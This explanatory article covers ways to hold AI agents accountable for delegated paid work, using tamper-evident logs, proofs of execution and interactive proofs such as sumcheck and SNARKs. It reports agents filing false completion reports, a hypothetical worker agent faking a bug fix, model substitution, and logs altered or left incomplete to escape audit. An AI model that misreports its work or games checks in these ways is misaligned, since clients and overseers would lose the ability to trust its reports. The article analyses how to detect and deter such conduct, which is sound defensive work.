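# Cryptographic proofs, smart contracts and reputation scores as ways to hold AI agents accountable for delegated work

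## What would it take to hold one AI agent to account for work done for another?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions such as running code, calling other software, sending messages and spending money. Agents have begun to hand parts of their work to other agents, some of which belong to other companies. In 2026 the crypto exchange OKX opened a marketplace where agents hire and pay each other and build up a record of past jobs, according to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents*. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Buy, Hire, and Pay Other Agents* (2026) reported that about 69,000 agents had made more than 165 million transactions by late April 2026 on x402, a protocol for small payments between programs. Those transactions totaled roughly 50 million dollars, or about 30 cents each.

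Researchers and companies have proposed three ways to hold an AI agent accountable for paid work it does for another: cryptographic proofs of what a program computed, smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold a payment until someone accepts the work) and reputation scores that sum up an agent's earlier jobs. All three leave a record, but it is harder to establish whether any of them shows that the agent did the job correctly.

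Suppose agent A, the client, runs payment software with a bug that charges some customers twice. A offers agent B, the worker, a fee of 10 to fix it. Doing the work properly costs B 8, and B delegates part of it, writing the tests, to a third agent, C. B earns 2 if it does the work honestly, but 9 if it changes a line or two at a cost of 1, writes a confident report and collects the fee.

### Hidden effort, hidden ability

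Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose interests differ from its own and whose conduct it cannot fully see. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the theory also applies to AI agents. A cannot see how much effort B makes once B has the job, which creates a temptation to slack that economists call moral hazard. B also knows better than A, before they agree on anything, whether it can do the job at all (the problem of adverse selection).

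Their example of hidden effort is a gold mine. A miner who works hard finds gold worth 2,000 dollars with probability 2/3 and gold worth 500 with probability 1/3. If the miner shirks, the probabilities are reversed. At a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the owner can expect 1,000. A bonus of 100 for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile to the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about 1,433. Payment by results solves the problem here only because anyone can recognise gold, whereas the value of a bug fix is harder to judge.

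Unlike the miner, an AI worker can also hide which model it uses. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses a contract that gives the worker a share $\alpha$ of the value of its output. Quality rises with the number of tokens $x$ (the units of text in which providers bill for models) that the worker uses: $q = M(1 - e^{-kx})$, where $M$ is the model's maximum accuracy and $k$ is how fast accuracy approaches it. If a token costs $c$, the worker uses no tokens unless its share exceeds $c/(Mk)$. The cheap model typically has the lower threshold, and the worker switches to the better one only at some higher share, if at all. For example, if the cheap model has a maximum accuracy of 60% and a threshold of 0.05, and the better one has a maximum of 90% and a threshold of 0.10, the worker switches at a share of about 0.42. A client who offers 0.40 therefore gets the cheap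 model and cannot observe this directly. The client can still influence the choice by offering a larger share, provided it can measure quality, which the paper assumes it can.

Substitution of this kind probably happens already. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints (addresses at which a model answers requests), 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares the answers with those typical of the model on offer. One Gemini model scored 83.82% on a set of medical questions through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint is statistical evidence and does not establish what the operator intended. A seller can also substitute the model on only some requests. No single response then reveals the substitution, according to *API-TAIL*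 (2026), which presents a method for detecting it.

An agent can also misreport its work without a motive to cheat. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 work reports by coding agents in real sessions with developers and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Those agents had no fee to win, so a client that relies on B's own account of the job can be misled even if B is not trying to cheat.

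In human organisations, an employer can read the logs, withhold a promotion or dismiss someone, and a customer can sue. A has few of these options, because it does not employ B and may not know that C exists. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whoever runs the layer that coordinates the agents in a multi-agent system is responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. But when three companies' agents hire each other on an open market, there may be no such operator. Courts are a weak substitute when the average payment is 30 cents, and sometimes there is nobody to sue. Of the 17 reselling services that Zhang and colleagues identified, individuals without a transparent identity ran 15, and four services had shut down by the time the audit came out.

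### Finding out and bearing the consequence

If A can discover that B shirked, the job is auditable, but there is accountability only if someone bears the consequence. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Mark Bovens on European government, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens did not require actual punishment, but its possibility distinguishes being answerable from merely handing over information.

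*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) applies this tradition to software agents and keeps its three phases, in which the worker gives its account, the other party questions it, and a judgement follows, with or without a sanction. The *AI Accountability Policy Report* from NTIA, a US government agency, describes a similar sequence, from information through independent evaluation to consequences such as liability.

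*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), however, counts a system as accountable if an auditor can determine whether it complied with policy and who was responsible, even if no penalty follows. The paper's main thesis, that there is no accountability without auditability, holds under either definition. But the stricter definition, which also requires a consequence, is more useful for paid work. If everybody knows that B shirked and B keeps the 10, B has no reason to behave differently next time. The opposite failure can also occur, when a client refuses to pay for good work and so imposes a consequence without having found anything out.

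### Five claims about a finished job

What would A need to find out? When B reports that it has fixed the bug, at least five different claims are in play.

- Identity: B did the work, and not somebody using B's name.
- Record: the log of the job is the one made at the time, and nobody has altered it since.
- Execution: this program, run on this input, produced this output.
- Result: the output meets the specification, the written statement of what counts as a finished task.
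- Intent: the specification says what A wanted.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails. A may know that it dealt with B and still have no trustworthy log, because B's operator keeps the log in an ordinary database and can edit it. This is nearly the norm. Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any protection against undetected changes to the record.

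An intact record can describe a run that never took place. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the logged actions. In the tasks that involved creating an agent, six reports conflicted with the logs, and four of those said that code worked or had passed checks when the final version had never run. Secure storage would keep such a report unaltered, but the report would still be false. Across the creation and optimisation tasks, all nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the logs. On this evidence, an agent's admission of failure is more credible than its claim of success.

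A program can run exactly as written and still produce the wrong result. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which a user's database was missing tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code split its instructions into chunks and discarded any that began with a comment, and every chunk did. A proof that this code ran as written would have been valid, even though the code created no tables.

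The gap between result and intent is the hardest to detect from within the job. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, so the figure doesn't show what current agents can do, but the kind of failure is more lasting. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes how an agent usually makes a tidy repair that passes the tests, and an expert then notices that it breaks an unwritten business rule. For instance, B might stop the double charges by ignoring any second payment of the same amount within an hour. This would pass every test,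 but customers who really did buy the same thing twice would get one of them free.

A does not have to verify the claims in order. If A can run a good set of tests on the repaired software, it learns that the repair works without knowing which model B used or whether C did most of the work. Proof of execution matters most when A cannot check the result directly, or when doing so would take too many resources.

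### A framework for delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, published in February 2026 by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, is the most complete proposal for organising all this. It is a design and reports no experiments, so it shows what a system might contain but not how well one works. It covers every stage of a task, from splitting it up and choosing a worker to monitoring, permissions and payment. The last stage is verification, and Tomašev and colleagues list four ways to do it.

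A can inspect the outcome directly, for example by running tests on the repaired code. If A lacks the skill or the access, it can use a third-party audit, in which a specialist agent, a human expert or a panel decides whether to accept the work. A cryptographic proof lets B show that a specified program ran correctly on a given input, if necessary without revealing the data to A. A fourth method, game-theoretic consensus, has several agents judge the work and rewards those who side with the majority. The hope is that judges who cannot confer will converge on the truth because it is the easiest answer to agree on. This method is weaker if the judges all run on the same underlying model and so make the same mistake.

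Under the framework's boldest rule, contract-first decomposition, a client should delegate a task only if somebody can verify its outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the client splits the task into smaller pieces until each can be checked with an available method. "Stop the double charging" might become a test from C that reproduces the fault, a change from B that makes the test pass, and a run of all the older tests. Tomašev and colleagues suggest building the rule into the messages agents exchange. A job offer would list the required evidence, such as a signed test log or a proof, and a worker that couldn't produce it would have to decline. They note that A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, has no standard place for such evidence, so a client would simply accept a task marked as complete.

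The rule makes each piece easier to judge, but whoever writes the checks must now make them capture what the work is meant to achieve, and good pieces can still fit together badly. B's rule about identical payments would pass all three of the checks above. Tomašev and colleagues concede that people can disagree over subjective work even with a precise rubric, and that some errors surface long after acceptance, so they add a procedure for disputes. They also concede that checking costs money. A check that costs 3 is more than B's entire profit, so either the fee rises or the check isn't done. For short, low-stakes tasks, they would skip these checks and procedures altogether. When B has delegated part of the work to C, they would have B verify that part and answer to A for the whole.

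### Hashes, signatures, commitments and blockchains

Nearly every scheme of this kind uses the same four cryptographic tools. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. The same file always produces the same bits, and changing one character produces a very different string. Nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If agent A stores the hash of agent B's log today, it can check next month whether B hands over the same log. Each log entry can also include the hash of the previous entry, so that if an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

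To make digital signatures, B keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. B signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly that message. The signer is normally B, but it could be a thief, or a company that uses one key for B and ten other agents. A receipt is a signed statement that an action or delivery took place.

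A commitment fixes data in advance without revealing them. Suppose A wants to try B's repair on test cases that B has not seen, but B worries that A will invent impossible ones afterwards. A joins the test cases to a long random number, publishes their combined hash, and reveals both after delivery. B then recomputes the hash to check that A has not changed the tests. The random number prevents B from discovering the tests early by hashing likely guesses until one matches.

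A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. They group transactions into blocks, each containing the hash of the previous one, and choose the next block by an agreed rule that gives weight to computing work or to money at stake. An attacker would need to control a large share of that weight to rewrite an old entry. The computers also run smart contracts and can check that a payment obeys the ledger's rules. But they cannot inspect A's payment software, so they will record a signed message that the bug is gone even if the message is false.

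### Three mechanisms against the five claims

Cryptographic proofs are most directly suited to verifying execution. It is an open question whether anyone can prove a large language model's run at an acceptable cost, and how often such a proof would establish anything about the result. A smart contract can lock A's payment of 10 and release it when the work is accepted, so the outcome depends on who accepts the work and what they check. A reputation score combines verdicts on B's earlier jobs. Its value to A depends on whether those verdicts came from real clients who had checked the results, and whether B is still the same agent, running the same model, that earned them.

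Combining the three mechanisms does not automatically close the gaps. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of systems for trade between agents, that every step of a job can work as designed and the outcome can still be wrong: the registry confirms who B is, the contract enforces the agreed price, and an authorised evaluator approves, but the approval is weak evidence about the work. The test for each mechanism is therefore which of the five claims could be false when A pays for the repair, without the evidence A holds showing it.

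## What does a signed record prove about what an agent did?

Before agent A pays agent B for the repair, it could ask for a log of everything B did. The log is of little use if B's operator can rewrite it afterwards, so designers start by making any changes visible.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Suppose B's log has four entries:

1. B accepts the job for a fee of 10.
2. B edits the payment code.
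3. B runs 40 tests, and 2 fail.
4. B delivers the repair.

If $H$ is the hash function and $e_i$ is entry $i$, a log that links its entries by their hashes, known as a hash chain, stores

$$h_1 = H(e_1),\quad h_2 = H(h_1, e_2),\quad h_3 = H(h_2, e_3),\quad h_4 = H(h_3, e_4),$$

and B signs each entry together with its hash. Now B's operator changes entry 3 to "all 40 pass". Anyone who recomputes the chain gets the same $h_1$ and $h_2$ as before, but a different $h_3$, and therefore a different $h_4$ as well. The stored hashes stop matching at entry 3.

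This catches only a careless edit. B's operator has the signing key, so it can recompute $h_3$ and $h_4$, sign them again and hand over a chain with no mismatch. A will notice only if somebody outside the operator's control kept the original $h_4$. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar chain for agents' permissions, and that chain has the same limit. A privileged user can rewrite the whole log, and only an outside copy of the latest hash exposes the change. Some designers therefore publish that hash on a blockchain, which they call anchoring. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) claims only that anchoring helps prove that a record existed and has not changed since.

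A needs every later entry to check one entry of a chain against the latest hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, covers every entry.

| Hash | Computed from | After the change to entry 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | entry 1 | same |
| $L_2$ | entry 2 | same |
| $L_3$ | entry 3 | different |
| $L_4$ | entry 4 | same |
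| $N_{12}$ | $L_1$ and $L_2$ | same |
| $N_{34}$ | $L_3$ and $L_4$ | different |
| Root | $N_{12}$ and $N_{34}$ | different |

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, B sends A the entry, $L_4$ and $N_{12}$. A hashes the entry to get $L_3$, combines it with $L_4$ to get $N_{34}$, combines that with $N_{12}$, and compares the result with the root it already holds. B needs to send only two hashes for a log of four entries, and 14 for a log of 10,000. B can also prove that it has only added to the log. If the log grows to six entries, the new root is the hash of the old root and $N_{56}$, so A needs only $N_{56}$ to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged.

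### Who writes the log?

B's signature on its own log shows that B stands by the log, but a dishonest B would sign a false one too. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes taking control of the log away from the agent. It describes a run as a triple $(C, T, R)$. The contract $C$ states who is acting, what that agent may do and until when, and does not concern payment. The event stream $T$ is a signed, hash-linked log. The replay context $R$ contains what is needed to repeat the run, such as the versions of the model and tools, the random seeds, and copies of the outside data that the agent received.

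The language model only proposes actions. A gateway allows or refuses each one, a component called the effector carries it out, and a recorder signs the entry. A checking program then accepts the run if the log is well formed (WF) and meets five conditions:

$$\mathrm{PoE}(C,T,R)=1 \iff \mathrm{WF} \land I_1 \land I_2 \land I_3 \land I_4 \land I_{5a}$$

The run must begin with permission under a contract still in force ($I_1$). The gateway must have allowed every action that had an effect ($I_2$), and refused actions must have had no effect ($I_3$). The hashes and signatures must be valid ($I_4$), and the replay material must match the hashes in the log ($I_{5a}$).

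Suppose an agent that may only look up share prices tries to place an order. The gateway refuses, and the recorder logs the refusal. If the log then shows a trade, condition $I_3$ fails. But if the trade goes through and is never logged, all the conditions can hold even though the agent broke the rules.

Rhodes and Kang therefore list trace completeness, meaning that the recorder logs every effect before it happens, as one of seven assumptions. The others are that nobody can forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash, that the gateway and the recorder are honest, that the log lists every outside input, and that the recorder's clock never runs backwards. They prove that an attacker's chance of getting a bad run accepted is at most a negligible cryptographic term plus $\epsilon_{tc} + \epsilon_{dep} + \epsilon_{clock}$, the chances that the assumptions about completeness, inputs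 and the clock fail, respectively. Those chances depend on how well the operator runs the system, and Rhodes and Kang do not estimate them. To support completeness, their design gives only the effector the credentials to change anything and requires it to wait for the recorder's signed acknowledgement before it acts, but a leaked password would defeat this.

On a single machine, the prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which increased the running time by 66% for one very short action but by 4.4% for a batch of fifty. It rejected every log in which Rhodes and Kang had bypassed the gateway or altered entries, in 10,000 trials of each attack. They point out that its design guarantees this, so the result confirms that the mechanism works as designed but is little evidence of how it would handle a cleverer attacker. If B's company runs the gateway and the recorder, A still has to trust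 that company.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for a different user, someone who runs agents on their own computer. Agents submit their actions to a program called PunkGo, which checks permissions and adds an entry to a Merkle tree. The design assumes that PunkGo and the hardware are trustworthy, but not that the agents are. Anyone with full control of the computer can stop PunkGo, edit its files and rebuild the tree. This matters less when only the owner uses the log, but a log on B's machine would be weak evidence for A unless B had shared the tree's root earlier.

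Zhang tested PunkGo by submitting five actions and then altering the third directly in storage. The altered action's hash no longer matched, and the proof against the original root failed. In another test, PunkGo logged the 15 permitted actions out of 20. By design, it made no entry for the 5 forbidden ones, so the log doesn't show an agent's attempts to overstep its permissions.

An agent runs a command outside PunkGo, then submits the exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure) and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks that the submission has the right format. Zhang acknowledges that the log therefore contains what agents claim to have done. B could run no tests, submit invented output and still obtain a valid proof that the entry is in the log.

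*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service the agent uses sign the record instead. For example, A might give B an access token for A's account at a code-hosting service. When B uploads a change, the service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, and hashes of what it received and sent back. It signs the receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only A can read it, and posts it to a public Merkle log. Later, A searches the log for receipts that carry the hash of its token. B and its operator don't have the service's key, so they cannot forge a receipt, even if they control everything on B's side.

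A must now trust the services. Figuera assumes that they keep their signing keys secret and that at least one of the services B calls is honest, since a service colluding with B can sign a receipt for something that never happened. Figuera's prototype, Sello, took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to verify one on a laptop with a simulated log and no network delay, so speed is hardly the obstacle. Services have no particular reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Even with wide adoption, an action that involves no participating service would leave no receipt. The log's operator could also return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and each of the ten would still pass every check.

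### Proofs that a web server sent something

B can also get evidence from a server that was not built to support such proofs. Web traffic normally runs over TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. TLS assures B that it is talking to the real server, but B cannot use it to prove to A what the server sent. B and the server share the keys that protect their messages, so B could have written the server's reply itself.

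TLSNotary, the best-known tool of its kind, brings in a third party called a notary. B and the notary jointly run B's side of the connection, so that neither can complete it alone and only B can read the messages. The notary then signs a commitment to the transcript. B can show A selected parts of the transcript and hide others, such as a password. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a related method, in which a zero-knowledge proof shows that certain data were in the server's response without revealing the rest.

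In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) applied TLSNotary to agents that call a language model over the web. The first message typically took 15% to 80% longer than an ordinary call, and the 32nd took roughly two to eight times as long, because the agent resends the whole conversation each time. The overhead depends on the length of the text rather than the size of the model, so this method adds far less overhead than proving the model's computation. They also built a trading agent that needed about 5.8 seconds for each authenticated decision, which is acceptable for occasional trades.

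All this shows only that a particular server sent particular data. Grigor and colleagues assume that the server behaves correctly, and the proof cannot test that assumption. If a price service publishes a wrong price, B can still prove that it received that price. In the repair job, B could upload 40 tests that cannot fail to a testing service and then prove that the service replied "40 passed". The notary must be honest too, because anyone with its signing key could make false transcripts pass. The design also does not yet stop B from running several sessions and showing A only the best one, or from presenting an old proof as new.

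### What an authentic log can leave out

A signature cannot show that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this using the claim that a person approved every email an agent sent. In one possible history, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The logs, hashes and signatures are identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict. "True" would be wrong in the second history and "false" would be wrong in the first, so a reliable rule can only answer "undecidable".

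An honest agent therefore cannot prove its honesty from its own log. It needs an independent record that would have shown the third email, such as the log of a mail server that every message must pass through. Refuting the claim is easier, because one unapproved email and a complete list of approvals are enough, even if other records are missing.

An agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, usually writes the log as well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify its log during the run. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

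Logs can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls at once, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs were missing calls that the model had made. Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. The best AI examiner flagged 49% of the logs that Dai and colleagues had altered and 5% of the unaltered ones. A human panel flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

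Comparing the harness's log with a second one worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept the second log outside the harness and recorded both the traffic with the model and the processes on the machine. On runs with a model from a vendor not used in the earlier tests, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. The tasks were short, at most seven minutes each, and the method requires trusting whoever keeps the second log, though the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls matched that log exactly. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

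Other designers limit what they promise about omissions. *HANSARD* (2026) numbers the messages on each monitored channel, so a missing message leaves a gap in the numbering, but messages an agent sends on an unmonitored channel leave no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that completeness is not one of its goals.

A false statement can also get into an independent log. Dai and colleagues built a harness that reported a failed test to the model as passed. The log of model traffic accurately recorded the false message the model received. Only the log of processes, which included the test program's exit code, showed that the test had failed, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

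Finally, a complete and accurate log can still describe bad work. B could have permission for every edit, a genuine test run and two logs that agree, and still have written the faulty rule about identical payments. Rhodes and Kang concede that a valid proof of execution does not show that the contract was well chosen or that a permitted action was wise. A might notice the rule by reading the full log, but developers often read only the agent's closing summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that such summaries referred to about one action in eleven across 5,115 coding sessions. Leaving out most steps isn't a fault in a summary, but the missing steps may include the one A needs to check.

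### When records deter

Defenders of signed logs can reply that it is enough for B to know its signature could be used against it later, even if the log doesn't prove good work at the moment of payment. This idea comes from research on networks of computers, particularly a 2007 system called PeerReview. Each computer keeps a signed log, and other computers, called its witnesses, replay it to check whether a correct program would have behaved that way. *TNIC* (2025) explains that whoever receives a message forwards it to the sender's witnesses, which check that it appears in the sender's log. This exposes omissions if at least one witness is honest.

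According to *AUDITA* (2026), PeerReview guarantees that a detected fault can be tied irrefutably to a faulty computer, and that a correct computer can always defend itself against a false accusation. The second guarantee helps an honest worker. If A later edits the payment code and the double charges return, B can show what it delivered.

Whether a log deters B depends on the chance of an audit and on what B stands to lose. Suppose A audits a share $p$ of jobs, an audit always exposes a fake, and B must then return the fee of 10. Faking the repair then earns $9 - 10p$ on average, against 2 for honest work, so B has reason to be honest only if $p$ is above 0.7. With a further penalty of 60, any $p$ above 0.1 is enough. But even a perfect log will not deter B if it can escape the penalty by dropping its name after a 30-cent job and starting again under another.

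The audit must also be able to establish the fault. PeerReview's witnesses can do this because they know exactly what a correct program would have done. Even so, *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (2021) notes that some faulty participants may remain under suspicion forever without being proven guilty. Signed logs are strongest when a participant breaks an explicit rule. *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (2019) describes the offending entry as evidence that anyone can check and its signer cannot deny. If A forbade B to open the customer database and B's signed log shows that B opened it, little is left to dispute. If A complains that the repair was careless, the log shows who changed which line and when, but somebody still has to judge the quality of the repair.

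## How can a proof show that a computation was run as stated?

Agent B reports that all 40 tests passed on the repaired payment software. A signed log shows that B made the report, but agent A can confirm the result only by running the tests again. Suppose the tests simulate a year of payments and take a full day on hardware that A doesn't have. A then needs evidence that takes far less computation to check than the tests take to run. Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, calls this the problem of delegating computation, in which a weak device hands work to a stronger one. B is called the prover because it supplies the evidence, and A is called the verifier because it checks it.

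### Interactive proofs

Some answers are easy to check without repeating the work. It can take a very long time to find a route that visits every town on a map exactly once, but anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it works. A day of test runs doesn't produce a result that can be checked this way.

Interactive proofs, introduced in the 1980s, let the verifier ask the prover random questions, so a dishonest prover cannot prepare the answers. There is still a small chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, and the proof system is sound if that chance is negligible. The early protocols could handle extremely hard problems, but they were impractical because an honest prover's work grew faster than any polynomial in the size of the input, even for fairly simple programs.

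*Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 conference paper, gives a protocol in which both the prover and the verifier are efficient. The protocol, now known as GKR, repeatedly applies an older one called sumcheck.

### Sumcheck on four numbers

Suppose B has the numbers 3, 3, 5 and 6 and claims they add up to 17. A could add these four numbers itself, but the method below also works for a billion numbers. A and B do all the arithmetic modulo 97, meaning they divide every result by 97 and keep the remainder.

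B labels the four numbers with the positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The polynomial

$$g(x,y) = 2x + xy + 3$$

has exactly these values at those positions. It also has a value everywhere else, for example at (10,4), and the protocol makes use of those extra values.

1. B adds over the second variable and leaves the first one open. This gives $g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 5X + 6$, which B sends to A. A checks that the values at $X=0$ and $X=1$ add up to the claim: $6 + 11 = 17$.
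2. A picks a random challenge, say 10. At $X = 10$, B's message has the value 56, so B must now show that $g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 56$.
3. B sends $g(10,Y) = 23 + 10Y$. A checks that $23 + 33 = 56$.
4. A picks a second challenge, say 4, at which B's message has the value 63. A computes $g(10,4) = 20 + 40 + 3 = 63$ itself, finds that the two agree, and accepts.

Now suppose B claims that the sum is 18. B could try to cheat by pretending that the last number is 7 and following the protocol with the matching polynomial, $2x + 2xy + 3$.

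| Step | B claims 17 | B claims 18 |
|---|---|---|
| B's first message | $5X + 6$ | $6X + 6$ |
| A's check | $6 + 11 = 17$ | $6 + 12 = 18$ |
| Value at challenge 10 | 56 | 66 |
| B's second message | $23 + 10Y$ | $23 + 20Y$ |
| A's check | $23 + 33 = 56$ | $23 + 43 = 66$ |
| Value at challenge 4 | 63 | 103, which is 6 modulo 97 |
| A's own value for $g(10,4)$ | 63 | 63 |

The false claim passes every check except the last. In the first round, B would have escaped detection if A had picked $X = 0$, the only point where the false line $6X + 6$ meets the true line $5X + 6$. Both lines give 6 there, so B could have answered honestly from then on. The chance of that was 1 in 97, and the second round gave B another 1-in-97 chance. B can choose other false lines, but any line that passes the check for 18 differs from the true one, so the two meet at most once. Over both rounds, B succeeds with probability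 at most 193/9,409, or about 2%.

In general, if the polynomial has $v$ variables and degree at most $d$ in each, A accepts a false claim with probability at most $vd/|\mathbb{F}|$, where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of possible challenges. The protocol takes one round per variable. A sum of $2^{30}$ numbers, just over a billion, needs 30 variables, so A checks 30 short messages and one value of $g$ instead of adding all the numbers.

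A 2% chance that a cheating prover succeeds is far too high for real use. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving runs of language models that does most of its arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, because processors handle numbers of that size well. It draws its challenges from larger number systems (fields) built on that prime, with about $2^{124}$ or $2^{248}$ elements. With 30 variables of degree 4, the bound on a cheating prover's chance of success is about 1 in 18 million if the challenges come from the small prime field, and below $2^{-117}$ if they come from the field of $2^{124}$ elements. At 1 in 18 million, a prover that can try again in private would soon succeed.

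### From a sum to a program

To apply sumcheck to a program, GKR first rewrites the program as a circuit, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. The gates form layers, with the output in layer 0 and the input at the bottom. Each gate's value is a sum over all pairs of gates in the layer below:

$$V_i(z) = \sum_{x,y} \Big[ \mathrm{add}_i(z,x,y)\,\big(V_{i+1}(x) + V_{i+1}(y)\big) + \mathrm{mult}_i(z,x,y)\,V_{i+1}(x)\,V_{i+1}(y) \Big]$$

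Here $V_i(z)$ is the value of gate $z$ in layer $i$. The function $\mathrm{add}_i(z,x,y)$ is 1 if gate $z$ adds the values of gates $x$ and $y$, and 0 otherwise. The function $\mathrm{mult}_i$ does the same for multiplication. All but one of the terms in the sum are therefore zero. As with the four numbers, the protocol replaces each of these functions with a polynomial that agrees with it at the 0/1 positions.

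B starts with a claim about the output. Sumcheck turns it into a claim about the values in layer 1 at random points, then another run turns that into a claim about layer 2, and so on. The last claim is about the input, which A has, so A can check it without computing the layers in between.

For a circuit with $S$ gates in $d$ layers and an input of length $n$, A's work is $n$ times a polynomial in $d$ and $\log S$. Making the circuit a thousand times larger adds about 10 to $\log_2 S$. The theorem guarantees only that A rejects a false claim at least half the time, but 40 independent repetitions reduce the chance that A accepts one to less than one in a trillion. This holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, because the guarantee depends only on how often two different polynomials can have the same value.

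GKR has two limitations for A's tests. A's work grows with the depth of the circuit, which is very deep if each simulated day of payments depends on the day before. A also has no time to read a huge circuit, so the theorem requires a circuit that can be generated from a short description. Most later systems therefore have the prover fix all the intermediate values in advance, so that the verifier can check every step of the program at once.

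### How a SNARK works

A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is such a proof sent as a single message. Many SNARK designs follow roughly the same steps.

**Equations.** The prover's software turns the program into equations. Suppose one line of A's test program calculates a refund. It sets $b$ to 1 if a charge of $a = 30$ is a duplicate and to 0 if it isn't, and the refund is $r = ba$. This becomes two equations:

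$$b(b-1) = 0, \qquad r = ba.$$

The first equation forces $b$ to be 0 or 1. B runs the program and records every intermediate value in a trace. In a correct trace, the left side minus the right side is zero for every equation. A gives each of these differences a random weight, and B uses sumcheck to prove that the weighted sum is zero. Without the weights, an error of 1 and an error of −1 would cancel out.

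**Commitment.** In the example with four numbers, A computed $g(10,4)$ itself, but it cannot do this for a trace it has never seen. If B could choose the trace after hearing the challenges, B could make almost any claim pass the checks, so B must commit to the trace first. If B built a Merkle tree over the plain values, A could open a hundred entries out of a billion and still miss the one that is wrong. Sable therefore first extends the data with an error-correcting code, which treats the values as points on a polynomial and doubles the number of points. The encodings of any two different traces then differ in at least half of all positions, so a few dozen random openings are very likely to expose a difference. A also needs further checks to show that B committed to something close to a proper encoding.

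The Fiat–Shamir transformation (1986) removes the need for A to be online to send challenges. Instead, B computes each challenge by hashing the claim and all the messages so far. In the small example, B would hash the four numbers, the claimed sum and the message $5X + 6$ to get the first challenge. A later recomputes the hashes and checks everything at once. Anyone else can check the same file, which is useful if A and B have a dispute.

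However, B can now experiment in private, changing its message slightly and hashing again whenever it gets an unfavorable challenge. With only 97 possible challenges, it would almost immediately find one that lets a false proof pass. Solberg puts Sable's soundness error at $2^{-103}$, a figure that includes a small puzzle the prover must solve to make each attempt require more computation. At a trillion hashes a second, B would need about 300 billion years to find a false proof that passes.

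**Zero knowledge.** A learns something about B's data from each sumcheck message. From $5X + 6$, for instance, A learns that the first two numbers add up to 6. To prevent this, B can commit to a random polynomial and run sumcheck on a random combination of it and the real one, so that the messages look random too. The openings of the commitment need similar protection. Sable leaves out both protections, and Solberg calculates that a system without them would reveal a company's secret model weights after about 20,000 proofs. This doesn't matter if the model's weights are already public.

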